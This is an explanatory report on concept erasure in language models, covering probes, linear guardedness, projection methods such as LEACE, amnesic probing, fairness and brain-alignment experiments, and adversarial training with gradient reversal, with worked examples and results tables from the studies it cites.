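# Removing One Property from a Language Model's Representations: Adversarial Training, Erasure and Amnesic Probing

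## What it means to remove a property from a representation

Concept erasure methods change a neural network's internal vectors to remove one chosen piece of information, such as the gender of a text's author or the part of speech of a word, while altering the vectors as little as possible. Most of the research concerns language models. Some researchers want classifiers that ignore a trait that should not count, such as an applicant's race in a hiring decision. Others remove information from a model to test whether the model needed it. Researchers call what they remove a "concept" or an "attribute"; this report calls it a *property*, meaning a feature of the text that someone can label.

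### Layers, activations and word prediction

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, these lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which reworks the numbers at each position separately. Both add their output to what is already there. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector for a token after layer $\ell$ is

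$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research. The numbers in these vectors are the model's *activations*, and the whole vector for a word or text at a given layer is its *representation*. In BERT-base, a small model on which researchers have run many removal experiments, each vector has 768 numbers.

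After the last layer, the model scores every word in its vocabulary against the final vector and turns the scores into probabilities. BERT is a masked model, trained to predict words that have been replaced by a mask symbol, using the words on both sides. The GPT, Llama and Qwen models predict the next word from the words before it.

What a representation has to contain depends on whether the model can see the word it predicts. When a left-to-right model has processed "The keys to the cabinet", the information that "keys" is plural has to reach the last position, because "are" comes next. BERT's vector for a visible word needs less information from context, because the word is already in the input. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) reports that BERT predicted the word correctly 94% of the time when it was visible and 57% of the time when it was masked. A property could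 easily matter in one setting and not in the other.

### What a probe can and cannot show

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from representations. To build one for part of speech, the researcher runs labelled sentences through the model, saves the vector for each word at some layer, and trains the classifier to predict the labels from the vectors, keeping the model frozen. Given "The cat meows for dinner", the probe should output determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun (example from Davies and Khakzar, 2024, *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*). The simplest probes are linear. For a property with two values, a linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. Nonlinear probes, usually small neural networks, can detect more complicated patterns.

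A high probe score shows that a property can be read from the vector, but it doesn't show that the model uses the property. Belinkov (2021) makes this point in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method. Researchers train the model on one task and the probe on another, and they compute the probe's score without using the model's own predictions.

Some of a probe's score may come from the probe's own learning rather than from the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained probes to predict the tags from the vectors of ELMo, an older language model. A probe can only succeed at this by recognising the word and memorising its tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. So a part-of-speech probe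 may be identifying the word rather than detecting its part of speech. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) raises the same concern about current probing work.

A model's vectors can contain a property that the model has no use for. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these models with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The same kind of model trained on an equal amount of ordinary data gave 82.9%. Much of the tense information apparently came from the pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started a model from random word vectors instead and trained it on the ordinary data, the probe's accuracy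 fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

Those models are small by today's standards, but the gap also appears in larger ones. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether linear directions in left-to-right models encode the larger category a thing belongs to. In Llama 3.1 8B the category was readable, and changing the vectors along the same directions had a fair amount of influence on the predicted words. In Qwen3 14B the category was often readable too, but changing the vectors affected the predictions only weakly, a difference that a probe alone would not have shown.

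Removing a property tests more directly whether a model uses it, by showing whether the model's predictions get worse without it. In BERT, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing it hurt word prediction. But as Barez and colleagues note, unchanged predictions do not prove that the model did not use the property, since it may hold a second copy or reach the same answer another way.

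### Removed for whom?

*Removing* (or erasing) a property means changing representations so that no classifier in a given class can predict the property from them any longer. Any claim of removal must specify the class, because one kind of classifier may be able to predict a property from a representation when another kind can't. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) use an early version of this idea in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They call a property "leaked" if someone can train a classifier to predict it better than chance, and "guarded" if no one can.

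Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, turned this into a formula. Write $X$ for the representation, $Z$ for the property and $V$ for the class of classifiers. Each classifier outputs probabilities, and its loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. Let $H_V(Z)$ be the lowest average loss that a classifier in $V$ can reach while ignoring the representation, and $H_V(Z \mid X)$ the lowest it can reach while using it. The difference is how much the representation helps:

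$$I_V(X \to Z) = H_V(Z) - H_V(Z \mid X)$$

A function $r$ that changes representations *guards* the property against $V$ if $I_V(r(X) \to Z) < \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. This means that the best classifier in $V$ does hardly better than a constant guess.

Suppose half of all nouns are plural. Predicting a 50% chance of plural every time gives a loss of one bit per noun. If the best linear classifier reduces the loss to 0.2 bits, the representation gives linear classifiers 0.8 bits of information per noun. After perfect removal, the best linear classifier's loss is one bit again. This case, where $V$ is the class of linear classifiers, is called *linear guardedness*. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) uses a version with no tolerance, in which a constant prediction must be optimal under every convex loss, including the one above.

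Linear guardedness is a much weaker condition than "no information remains". Suppose each noun is a dot on a sheet of paper, with the singular nouns in a tight cluster in the middle and the plural nouns in a ring around it. A linear classifier is a straight line across the page, and no straight line separates the cluster from the ring. The two groups also have the same average position, which Belrose and colleagues prove is exactly the condition for linear guardedness. But a dot's distance from the centre still shows whether the noun is singular or plural, and a small neural network can learn to use that distance, so all the information about number remains.

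(There is a wrinkle here. Draw a line that slices off part of the ring, call everything beyond it plural and everything else singular, and more than half the dots get the right label. Linear guardedness is a statement about loss, so it does not rule this out. Ordinary training would not normally settle on such a line, because it minimises a loss, but the line exists.)

Belrose and colleagues argue that the model cannot use the leftover information about a property if no classifier in the class can beat a constant guess, provided the class is expressive enough compared with the model. Linear classifiers are much less expressive than the layers above a typical edit, but Belrose and colleagues reply that networks seem to encode many features linearly, so linear removal may be enough in practice. However, even a single linear layer above the edit can sometimes expose the property. Ravfogel and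 colleagues describe data in four clusters, one in each quarter of a plane. No linear classifier can predict the property directly, but a four-way linear classifier can identify the quarter, which reveals the property. A language model makes the same type of many-way decision when it chooses a word from its vocabulary.

The strongest standard is statistical independence, which means that no classifier of any kind can use the changed representation to predict the property better than it could without it. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) aim for this standard in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* and prove that an ideal version of their method meets it while keeping everything else. The proof assumes that the property is independent of everything worth keeping, which they call idealized, and training on a finite sample may not reach the ideal.

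### Deleting a direction

The basic tool for linear removal is *projection*. A linear probe for a two-valued property has one weight per number in the vector, so its weights form a vector $w$ of their own, which points in some direction. Projection subtracts from the representation $h$ whatever part of it lies along $w$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Suppose each representation has only two numbers, and a probe with weights $w = (1, 1)$ adds them and predicts "plural" if the total is above 6. Let "key" be $(3, 1)$, with a total of 4, and "keys" be $(5, 3)$, with a total of 8. The probe gets both right. For "key", $h \cdot w = 4$ and $\lVert w \rVert^2 = 2$, so projection subtracts $2 \times (1, 1)$ and leaves $(1, -1)$. For "keys", it subtracts $4 \times (1, 1)$, which also leaves $(1, -1)$. Both totals are now zero, so the probe can no longer distinguish singular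 from plural. Another singular noun, "cabinet", moves from $(1, 3)$ to $(-1, 1)$, so "key" and "cabinet" can still be told apart.

The operation removes everything that varies along $w$, including information other than grammatical number, such as how common a word is. The loss of this other information is called *collateral damage*. Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) note in *Null It Out* that, among comparable projections that stop the probe from detecting the property, this one changes the distances between vectors least. They also found that removing one direction is rarely enough. Each vector has hundreds of numbers, so several directions can each carry part of the property, and a newly trained probe often finds another.

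### What gets changed: weights or activations

Researchers remove a property by changing either the weights of the *encoder*, the part of the model that produces the representation, or the activations it outputs. In amnesic probing, they use the probe only to find the property or to check afterwards whether it is gone.

Removing a property by changing the weights means retraining the encoder. In Elazar and Goldberg's set-up, the encoder learns a main task, such as predicting the sentiment of a tweet, while an *adversary*, a classifier trained alongside it, learns to predict the target property from the encoder's output. Each update pushes the encoder to do well on the main task and to make the adversary fail, usually through gradient reversal. Belinkov describes a later version by Feder and colleagues that adds a second classifier and trains the encoder to help it, so that a chosen property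 is preserved.

Editing leaves the weights unchanged and applies a fixed function, such as the projection above, to each representation the encoder produces. The altered vector then goes to the next layer or to a separate classifier. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, call this route "post-hoc" and the route that changes the weights "fine-tuned".

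Either retraining the encoder or editing its representations may be enough for someone who just needs a fair classifier, though editing usually takes less computation because it can work from saved vectors. The choice matters more for someone who wants to explain a particular model, because a retrained encoder is a different model and may have learned to do its task without the property. If it still performs well, that is little evidence of how the original did the task. Elazar and colleagues edited BERT's activations for this reason.

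### A short history

Both routes go back about a decade. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for a gender direction in word vectors and projected it out, and Ganin and colleagues published work on adversarial training with gradient reversal. Elazar and Goldberg tried the adversarial approach on tweets in 2018 and found that a fresh classifier could still partly recover the author's race, gender or age after the adversary's accuracy had dropped to chance. In 2020 *Null It Out* used repeated projection, which Elazar and colleagues then used for amnesic probing in work first released that year and published in a journal in 2021. In 2023 Belrose and colleagues replaced the repeated training of probes with a formula that needs only simple statistics of the data. Nonlinear methods existed by then but had few guarantees, and Akbari and colleagues showed in 2026 that nonlinear classifiers could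 still partly recover protected properties after several of these methods had been applied. Their own method, Obliviator, works in small steps and tries to preserve the information the main task needs at each step. In October 2026 Simai and colleagues reported a better balance between removal and usefulness than Obliviator's, without using any labels from the main task. Their method can also rebuild a representation with a different value of the property.

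## Choosing the purpose, the property and the test of success

Researchers remove properties to make a classifier fairer, to explain a model's behaviour or to compare language models with the brain. Success means something different in each case, so a removal that serves one purpose may be useless for another.

### A fairer classifier

*LEACE* includes a typical fairness experiment. The data are short biographies, each labelled with the person's profession and gender (recorded as one of two values). Belrose and colleagues ran each biography through BERT and kept the last-layer vector for the special token that BERT places at the start of a text. They trained a linear classifier to predict profession from this vector and compared its errors on women's and men's biographies.

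Their measure is the gap in true positive rates. The true positive rate for nurses is the share of actual nurses whom the classifier labels as nurses. If it finds 90% of the female nurses and 70% of the male ones, the gap for that profession is 0.2. To get one number for the whole classifier, they square the gaps, average them over the set of professions $C$ and take the square root:

$$\text{GAP} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{y \in C} \left(\text{TPR}_{\text{women},\,y} - \text{TPR}_{\text{men},\,y}\right)^2}$$

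| | Profession accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Gender removed, classifier not refitted | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Gender removed, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The edit uses a formula to make the average vector for women equal the average for men. It cut the gap by more than half and lowered accuracy by two points. The remaining bias also followed stereotypes less closely, with the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women falling from 0.867 to 0.392. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier to the edited vectors, accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but about two thirds of the improvement in the gap disappeared.

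The likely reason is that the edit equalises women's and men's averages across all professions, whereas the gap compares women and men within a profession. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if gender and profession are associated, and a linear classifier can still tell the professions apart, then equal averages overall require unequal averages within at least one profession.

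Suppose the data contain only nurses and surgeons, and 80% of the women but 20% of the men are nurses. A linear score for "nurse" is one point higher for nurses than for surgeons of the same gender. If male surgeons average 0 and male nurses average 1, men as a whole average 0.2. After the edit, women must also average 0.2, so female surgeons average −0.6 and female nurses average 0.4. Female nurses now score 0.6 points below male nurses, so a cut-off that works for the men will miss many of the female nurses.

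With many professions this forced difference is smaller, because each profession employs only a small share of either gender. But gender may also show up along one direction among nurses and along another among surgeons. For a property with two values, LEACE removes a single direction, and He and colleagues show that at least one of these differences must then survive. The old classifier fixed its weights before the edit and couldn't adapt to what was left. A refitted one uses anything that improves accuracy, including leftover traces of gender. (He and colleagues ran their experiments on images, but the algebra holds for any vectors.)

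When the aim is fairness, the developer has to decide whether anyone will retrain a classifier on the edited vectors, and measure the gap under those conditions. Someone who publishes the vectors should assume that users will retrain one. The same applies when the aim is robustness. In a medical example from He and colleagues, image classifiers can use a chest tube as a shortcut for diagnosing a collapsed lung, because so many patients with that diagnosis have one.

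### An explanation of a model's behaviour

When the purpose is explanation, the encoder and the layers above the edit both have to keep their old weights rather than be refitted, because a retrained model may have learned to do the task without the property.

Damage to unrelated information is also more serious when the edit is meant to explain the model. The developer of a fair classifier loses some accuracy and can decide whether the loss is acceptable, but in an explanation the damage may look like evidence that the model used the property. Elazar and colleagues therefore compare the edit with the removal of random directions and also try giving the true labels back.

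"Amnesic Probing" starts with an ordinary probe, because if no probe can find the property in the original vectors, there is nothing to test. After the edit, it measures how often BERT still predicts the right word and how far its probabilities for the whole vocabulary have moved. The second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, can detect a change even when the top-ranked word stays the same.

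### A comparison with the brain

A linear regression can predict part of a person's brain activity from a language model's vectors for the words the person is hearing or reading. Researchers call the accuracy of these predictions *brain alignment*. They can test whether a property contributes to alignment by removing that property from the vectors and measuring how much alignment falls.

Oota, Gupta and Toneva (2022), in *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models*, used recordings of 18 people listening to the same story. The scanner took an image every 1.5 seconds, 2,226 per person. For each of BERT's 12 layers, the procedure was:

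1. Label each of the story's 8,267 words with a property of its sentence. There were six properties: sentence length, depth of the syntactic tree, the sequence of largest phrases ("top constituents"), tense, number of the subject and number of the object.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the word's vector from the label, and subtract the prediction from the vector.
3. Fit new regressions that predict activity at each point in the brain, one from the original vectors and one from the edited ones.
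4. Compare how well the two sets of predictions correlate with recordings held out from the fitting.

Step 2 uses regression to remove differences between the groups' average vectors. If the vectors for words in past-tense sentences average 2 units higher in some coordinate than those for words in present-tense sentences, the regression closes that gap by shifting each vector according to its word's label. Unlike a projection, it needs a label for every word it edits. The method therefore suits one fixed story, but not a classifier that has to handle new applicants.

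Removing any of the six properties significantly lowered alignment at every layer, and GPT-2 gave similar results. Removing a made-up property with random labels did not significantly lower it. This control is limited because random labels predict almost nothing about the vectors, so the regression subtracts almost nothing. It shows that the procedure itself does not lower alignment, but it does not test the effect of subtracting as much other information as is lost when a real property is removed.

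BERT's middle layers predict the brain best, and Oota, Gupta and Toneva asked which property explains this. For each of six properties, they measured how much removing it reduced probe accuracy and brain alignment at each layer, then correlated the two drops across layers. For the whole brain, the correlation was 0.451 for top constituents and 0.443 for tree depth, compared with 0.216 to 0.263 for the other four properties. Syntax therefore seems to matter most, though a correlation of 0.45 explains only about a fifth of the variation. Substantial alignment remained after they removed all six properties.

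Later work found that much simpler features can produce alignment. *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics* (Oota, Çelik and colleagues, 2023) used brain recordings of six people who read and listened to the same stories. Removing the number of letters in each two-second stretch from BERT's vectors lowered alignment during reading by 80–100% in early visual areas, but by only 0–20% in the areas that handle language at a later stage. In speech models, which take audio as input, alignment in these later language areas fell to chance once the low-level features were removed, so it had not depended on the meaning of the words. *Multi-modal brain encoding models for multi-modal stimuli* (2025) extends the design to models that combine video and sound. In one type of model, removing the video features lowered alignment in language and visual regions, but removing the audio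 features made no difference.

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) found that sentence length, sentence position and word vectors that ignore context largely explained how well trained language models aligned with brain recordings in the dataset they examined. A study that removes a property such as syntactic depth should therefore check that any loss of alignment isn't due to sentence length, which tends to vary with depth. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues also warn against shuffling the recordings before splitting them into training and test sets, and recommend testing on unbroken stretches instead.

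Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, reversed this design by removing whatever in the vectors predicts brain activity and measuring the effect on language ability. They retrained BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model with gradient reversal so that the vectors predicted brain recordings badly, while a second objective preserved word prediction. A control model went through the same training with the brain images in shuffled order. They then trained probes for more than 200 linguistic tasks on both models. Overall, the control model scored higher significantly more often than the other model. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama and just missed significance for GPT-2 on one set of recordings (p = 0.055). On the other set, where the removal had worked less well, GPT-2's results were inconsistent.

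Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. Their shuffled control is good because it exposes the model to the same adversarial training. But "whatever predicts brain activity" is hardly a single property. If syntax and word meaning help to predict brain activity, as the earlier studies suggest, then removing everything predictive also removes some syntax and meaning, and probes for those will do worse. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) further complicates the conclusion, because it found that compressing language models harmed their handling of syntax, discourse and word forms without consistently reducing brain alignment.

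### Decisions to make before the edit

**Labels.** An edit removes what the labels describe, including their mistakes. Oota, Gupta and Toneva took their labels from an automatic parser, and Belrose and colleagues used an automatic tagger for their largest part-of-speech experiments. For their medical data, He and colleagues chose chest X-rays on which experts had outlined the tubes, because the widely used public collections derive their labels from written reports. How the labels are coded also matters. Oota and colleagues divided sentence length into three classes but gave the regression a single number per word. Regression on a single number can shift the vectors along only one direction, but making the averages of three classes equal may require two directions.

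**Layer and position.** Elazar and colleagues found that a linear probe on BERT's final vectors identified fine-grained parts of speech with 89.5% accuracy when the word was visible and 78.3% when it was masked. Predicting masked words is closer to BERT's training task, so an explanation of word prediction should include masked positions. The layer where a probe does best may also be the wrong one to edit. When Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech from one BERT layer at a time, the edit at layer 11 harmed word prediction most, although earlier work had found the property easiest to read from earlier layers.

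**Properties to keep.** Judging whether an edit was selective requires a list of the properties it should preserve. The list should include those most closely associated with the target, because they are most at risk. In the story used in the brain study, the labels for subject number and object number were highly correlated. Averaged over BERT's layers, removing object number reduced a probe's accuracy on subject number from about 94% to 71%, while removing any of the other four properties left it at about 87%. Tense was affected much less. Its probe's accuracy was 87.7% before any edit and at least 86.9% after the removal of any other property.

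**The class of classifiers to defeat** depends on what will read the edited vectors. The brain studies predict activity with linear regressions, so Oota, Gupta and Toneva argue that linear removal is enough for their purpose. A linear profession classifier is a similar case. A linear guarantee does not fully cover the later layers of a language model, or many of the classifiers an outsider might train on published vectors, because these are nonlinear.

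### Checks that apply to any method

The basic check is to train a new probe on edited vectors and test it on edited vectors that were not used to fit the probe or the edit. Testing on the data used to fit the edit can be meaningless. He et al. point out that LEACE makes the group averages exactly equal on its own fitting data, so a fully trained linear probe must score at chance on that data, even if the edit works badly on other data. They fitted the edit on one part of their data, trained the attacking classifiers on another and tested on a third. The error on new data matters more when the vectors are long and the fitting sample is small. For a strong property, the squared difference left between the group averages on new data grows in proportion to $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $n$ the number of examples.

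A probe's accuracy needs to be compared with the *majority-class baseline*, the score from always guessing the most common label. In Elazar and colleagues' data, 86.1% of words have the same named-entity label because most words aren't names, so a probe with 86% accuracy does no better than always guessing that label. For coarse part of speech, the baseline is 31.8%. Elazar and colleagues kept removing directions until a new probe scored within one point of the baseline on development data.

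Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, added a separate round of probing after the edit. For grammatical relations between words, where the baseline is 11.4%, accuracy fell from about 75% to 14.3% with LEACE and to 9.7% with repeated projection. A probe that scores below the baseline is doing worse than a constant guess, so the lower figure doesn't mean that repeated projection removed more of the property. Accuracy can also stay at the baseline while the probe's probabilities still carry some information, so the probe's loss is worth reporting as well.

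If the property is associated with the main task, researchers should repeat the check within each class of that task. Pooling nurses and surgeons can hide a gender difference among the nurses, as the biographies example shows.

Probes for the properties to be kept can detect collateral damage only to those properties. The size of the edit gives a rough idea of the damage to others. It can be measured as the average squared distance between old and new vectors, or as the number of independent directions lost. In one BERT experiment, Belrose and colleagues found that 20 rounds of repeated projection removed 360 of the 768 directions and still left part of speech readable above the baseline, whereas LEACE removed 17. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the cosine similarity, or agreement in direction, between vectors before and after the edit, and found that repeated projection changed them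 much more than LEACE did. A very large edit is unlikely to be selective, though a small one isn't necessarily selective either.

When the edited vectors go back into the model, later layers may rebuild the property, so it is also necessary to train new probes at each layer above the edit. In "The keys to the cabinet", for example, an edit might remove plural number from the vector at "cabinet", the position from which the model predicts the verb. If the vector at "keys" still contains plural number, attention in the next layer can copy it back to "cabinet". Editing every position prevents this copying, but a later layer may still convert information that a linear probe couldn't read into a form that it can read.

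Editing every layer is a possible remedy, but Belrose and colleagues warn that an edit at one layer changes the vectors that all later layers produce, so edits fitted separately on the unedited model may fail when applied together. They instead work through the layers in order, fitting each edit to the vectors the model produces with all earlier edits in place.

### Probes trained before and after the edit

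Researchers can test an edit with a probe trained on the original vectors or with one trained on the edited vectors, and the results can differ completely. Suppose a probe trained on the original vectors reads grammatical number from the first coordinate, and an edit swaps the first and second coordinates of every vector. That probe may fail because number is now in the second coordinate. The edit has removed no information, though, and a probe trained on the edited vectors will learn to read number from its new position.

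If a probe trained after the removal fails, that is evidence that this kind of classifier can no longer learn the property. A probe trained before the removal has fixed weights, so its failure is evidence only that those weights no longer detect the property where it used to be. The old probe is too weak a test for fairness or privacy, because an attacker can always train a new one. The refitted profession classifier shows the same problem.

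The old probe is better suited to explanation. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) argue in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that someone studying an existing model needs to know whether the model already uses a property, not whether further training could teach it to. The model's later layers have fixed weights, as an old probe does. Canby and colleagues therefore judge edits with *validation probes*, trained on the original vectors but on different examples from those used to build the edit. Each set of examples is 40% of the data, and the remaining 20% is for testing. They call an edit *complete* if it fully changes the target property as measured by these probes, and *selective* if the probes' predictions for other properties stay the same.

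The two kinds of probe also have different targets after a perfect removal. If 80% of nouns are singular, a new probe with nothing to go on should learn to predict an 80% chance of singular. Canby and colleagues want their validation probe to predict 50%, on the grounds that a vector with no information about number shouldn't favour either value. (An old probe trained on such lopsided data may lean towards the singular anyway, so this target works best with balanced labels.)

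However, a probe trained before the edit is an imperfect substitute for the model, because the later layers may read the property in a way that the probe never learned. In the coordinate-swapping example, those layers would also misread everything else in the vector. An explanation is better supported if probes trained after the edit also fail.

The difference also affects how to read the brain study's own check. Oota, Gupta and Toneva report these average accuracies over BERT's 12 layers:

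| Property | Majority-class baseline | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 42.8% | 71.8% | 45.3% |
| Tree depth | 50.4% | 76.8% | 41.8% |
| Top constituents | 53.6% | 78.7% | 46.3% |
| Tense | 66.3% | 87.7% | 46.4% |
| Subject number | 83.2% | 94.6% | 51.8% |
| Object number | 80.8% | 94.3% | 50.2% |

For subject number, the probe scored more than 30 points below a constant guess. A probe trained on this story's edited vectors would normally have learned at least to give the more common answer, so the low scores suggest that the original probes, which were trained on other sentences, were not refitted after the edit. The regressions that predict brain activity were refitted, so training new probes would have been the more relevant check.

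## Retraining the model against an adversary

One way to make a property unreadable is to train the encoder against a classifier that is learning to predict it from the encoder's representations. The usual technique, *gradient reversal*, was developed for classifying unlabelled data using labelled data of another kind. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) trained networks to predict sentiment from representations that revealed as little as possible about the kind of product being reviewed (the target property), so that a classifier trained on labelled book reviews would also work on unlabelled reviews of kitchen appliances.

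### How gradient reversal works

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The gradient of a loss is how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Each update lowers the loss by subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. Gradient reversal flips the sign of the gradient of the adversary's loss before it reaches the encoder.

The network has an encoder, a main-task classifier and an adversary. A training step goes like this:

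1. The encoder turns each text into a representation. The main classifier predicts the main-task label from it, and the adversary predicts the target property from the same vector. Their errors give two losses, $L_{\text{main}}$ and $L_{\text{adv}}$.
2. Each classifier updates its own weights to lower its own loss, so the adversary gets better at reading the property.
3. Both gradients continue back to the encoder. The main classifier's gradient arrives unchanged. The adversary's passes through a *gradient reversal layer*, which multiplies it by $-\lambda$.
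4. The encoder updates its weights with the sum of the two.

With $\theta$ for the weights of each part and $\mu$ for the size of the step, the updates are

$$\theta_{\text{enc}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{enc}} - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{main}}}{\partial \theta_{\text{enc}}} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta_{\text{enc}}}\right)$$

$$\theta_{\text{main}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{main}} - \mu \frac{\partial L_{\text{main}}}{\partial \theta_{\text{main}}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{adv}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{adv}} - \mu \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta_{\text{adv}}}$$

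In this example, the learning rate is $\mu = 0.1$, and a single encoder weight has a main-task gradient of 0.3 and an adversary gradient of 0.5. Without the reversal layer, the gradients add up to 0.8 and the weight falls by 0.08, which makes the property easier to read. With reversal and $\lambda = 1$, they combine to $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$, so the weight rises by 0.02. This raises the adversary's loss, but also the main-task loss. With $\lambda = 0.5$, they combine to $0.3 - 0.25 = 0.05$, and the weight falls by 0.005 because the main-task gradient is larger than the scaled adversary gradient. $\lambda$ therefore sets how much main-task performance the training gives up to remove the property.

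The reversal layer has no weights of its own and leaves the vector unchanged in the forward pass, so it is easy to add to an ordinary network. The version that multiplies by $-\lambda$ comes from an earlier paper, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). Ganin and colleagues flip only the sign and put $\lambda$ on the adversary's loss, which also slows the adversary's own learning whenever $\lambda$ is small. In their image experiments they avoided this by keeping the adversary's weight at 1 and raising $\lambda$ for the encoder alone:

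$$\lambda_p = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-10p}} - 1$$

where $p$ runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. The encoder ignores the adversary at first, when the adversary's gradients are mostly noise. A tenth of the way through training $\lambda$ is 0.46, and by halfway it is 0.99.

The encoder and the main classifier jointly minimise $L_{\text{main}} - \lambda L_{\text{adv}}$, while the adversary minimises $L_{\text{adv}}$. If the adversary were always the best classifier in its class, the encoder could never push $L_{\text{adv}}$ above the loss of a constant guess, because the adversary could always make that guess. An encoder that reached this ceiling would have guarded the property against every classifier in that class. In practice, the adversary is only one classifier, partway through its training.

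### A fresh classifier recovers the property

Elazar and Goldberg tested how much this matters. They trained an LSTM encoder, a network that reads a text one word at a time, on about 160,000 tweets for each data set. One main task was to predict whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis, and the other was to predict whether it had mentioned another user, after the emojis and user names had been deleted. The target properties were the author's race, gender and age, each with two values. The race labels came from a statistical model that used the author's location and choice of words, so they partly reflect dialect. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50% of the time on every task.

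During training, the adversary's accuracy on race rose at first and then dropped to around 50%, where it stayed. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the *attacker*, on its output. After 50 passes through the data the adversary scored 49.0% and the attacker 56.0%, although both had the same architecture and used the same tweets. The other combinations gave similar results:

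| Main task and target property | Main-task accuracy, no adversary | With adversary | Attacker's accuracy, no adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 81.2% | 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 77.5% | 75.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 74.7% | 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In the sentiment task, adversarial training eliminated more than half of the attacker's advantage over guessing when predicting race, but for gender it eliminated only about a sixth. The attacker predicted race even more accurately, at 59.7%, on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training.

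### Why beating one adversary does not beat them all

The attacker trained on a fixed encoder, but had no more capacity or data than the adversary. The adversary trains on vectors from an encoder that changes at every step. If it predicts race from one direction in the representation, the encoder's updates weaken or reverse race along that direction, and some of the information ends up along another. By the time the adversary has adjusted its weights, the encoder has changed again. The adversary can therefore score around 50% throughout training even though the vectors always encode race, and a classifier trained on the frozen encoder will find it.

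The adversary's failure shows only that one set of weights can't predict the property, as does the failure of a probe trained before an edit. Accuracy below 50% isn't evidence that the property is gone either. If the property has two equally common values, a classifier that is right 43% of the time is as informative as one that is right 57% of the time, because reversing its answers makes it right 57% of the time.

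Elazar and Goldberg found the gap surprising and tested whether overfitting explained it. If the encoder and adversary had fully removed the property from the representations of the training tweets but not from those of other tweets, attackers trained on 90% of the training tweets should have scored about 50% on the remaining 10%. They scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, so overfitting was not the reason.

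Elazar and Goldberg also combined parts of two encoders, one trained without an adversary and one trained against five. The attacker scored 59.3% on race when the word vectors came from the encoder trained without an adversary and the recurrent part, which reads words in sequence, came from the other. The opposite combination gave 67.8%, so most of the leak came from the recurrent part. The word vectors also contributed. Tweets that nearly all of ten attackers classified correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which the attackers split evenly. A rare word's vector receives few updates during training, so it may change little.

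### Stronger adversaries and more of them

If one adversary is too weak, the obvious remedies are to enlarge it, give it more weight or add others. Elazar and Goldberg tried adversaries with up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 5, and groups of two, three or five adversaries that started from different random weights. The table gives the attacker's accuracy for the best setting of each kind:

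| | Race (sentiment task) | Gender (mention task) | Age (mention task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard adversary | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Best larger adversary | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Best other value of $\lambda$ | 56.8% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Five adversaries | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

No remedy brought the attacker's accuracy down to 50%, and none was best for all three properties. Strengthening the adversary didn't steadily improve the results. For age, the attacker's accuracy was 54.3% when the adversary had 500 hidden units but 60.2% when it had 5,000, which is worse than with no adversary. Picking the best of several noisy results afterwards also makes the larger adversaries and the other values of $\lambda$ look better than they are.

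Too much adversarial pressure can keep the model from learning the main task. With $\lambda = 5$ the sentiment classifier never got above 50%, and with ten adversaries the model also failed to learn the main task. Combining the remedies didn't help, nor did periodically resetting the adversary's weights or training the adversary for a while before passing its gradients to the encoder.

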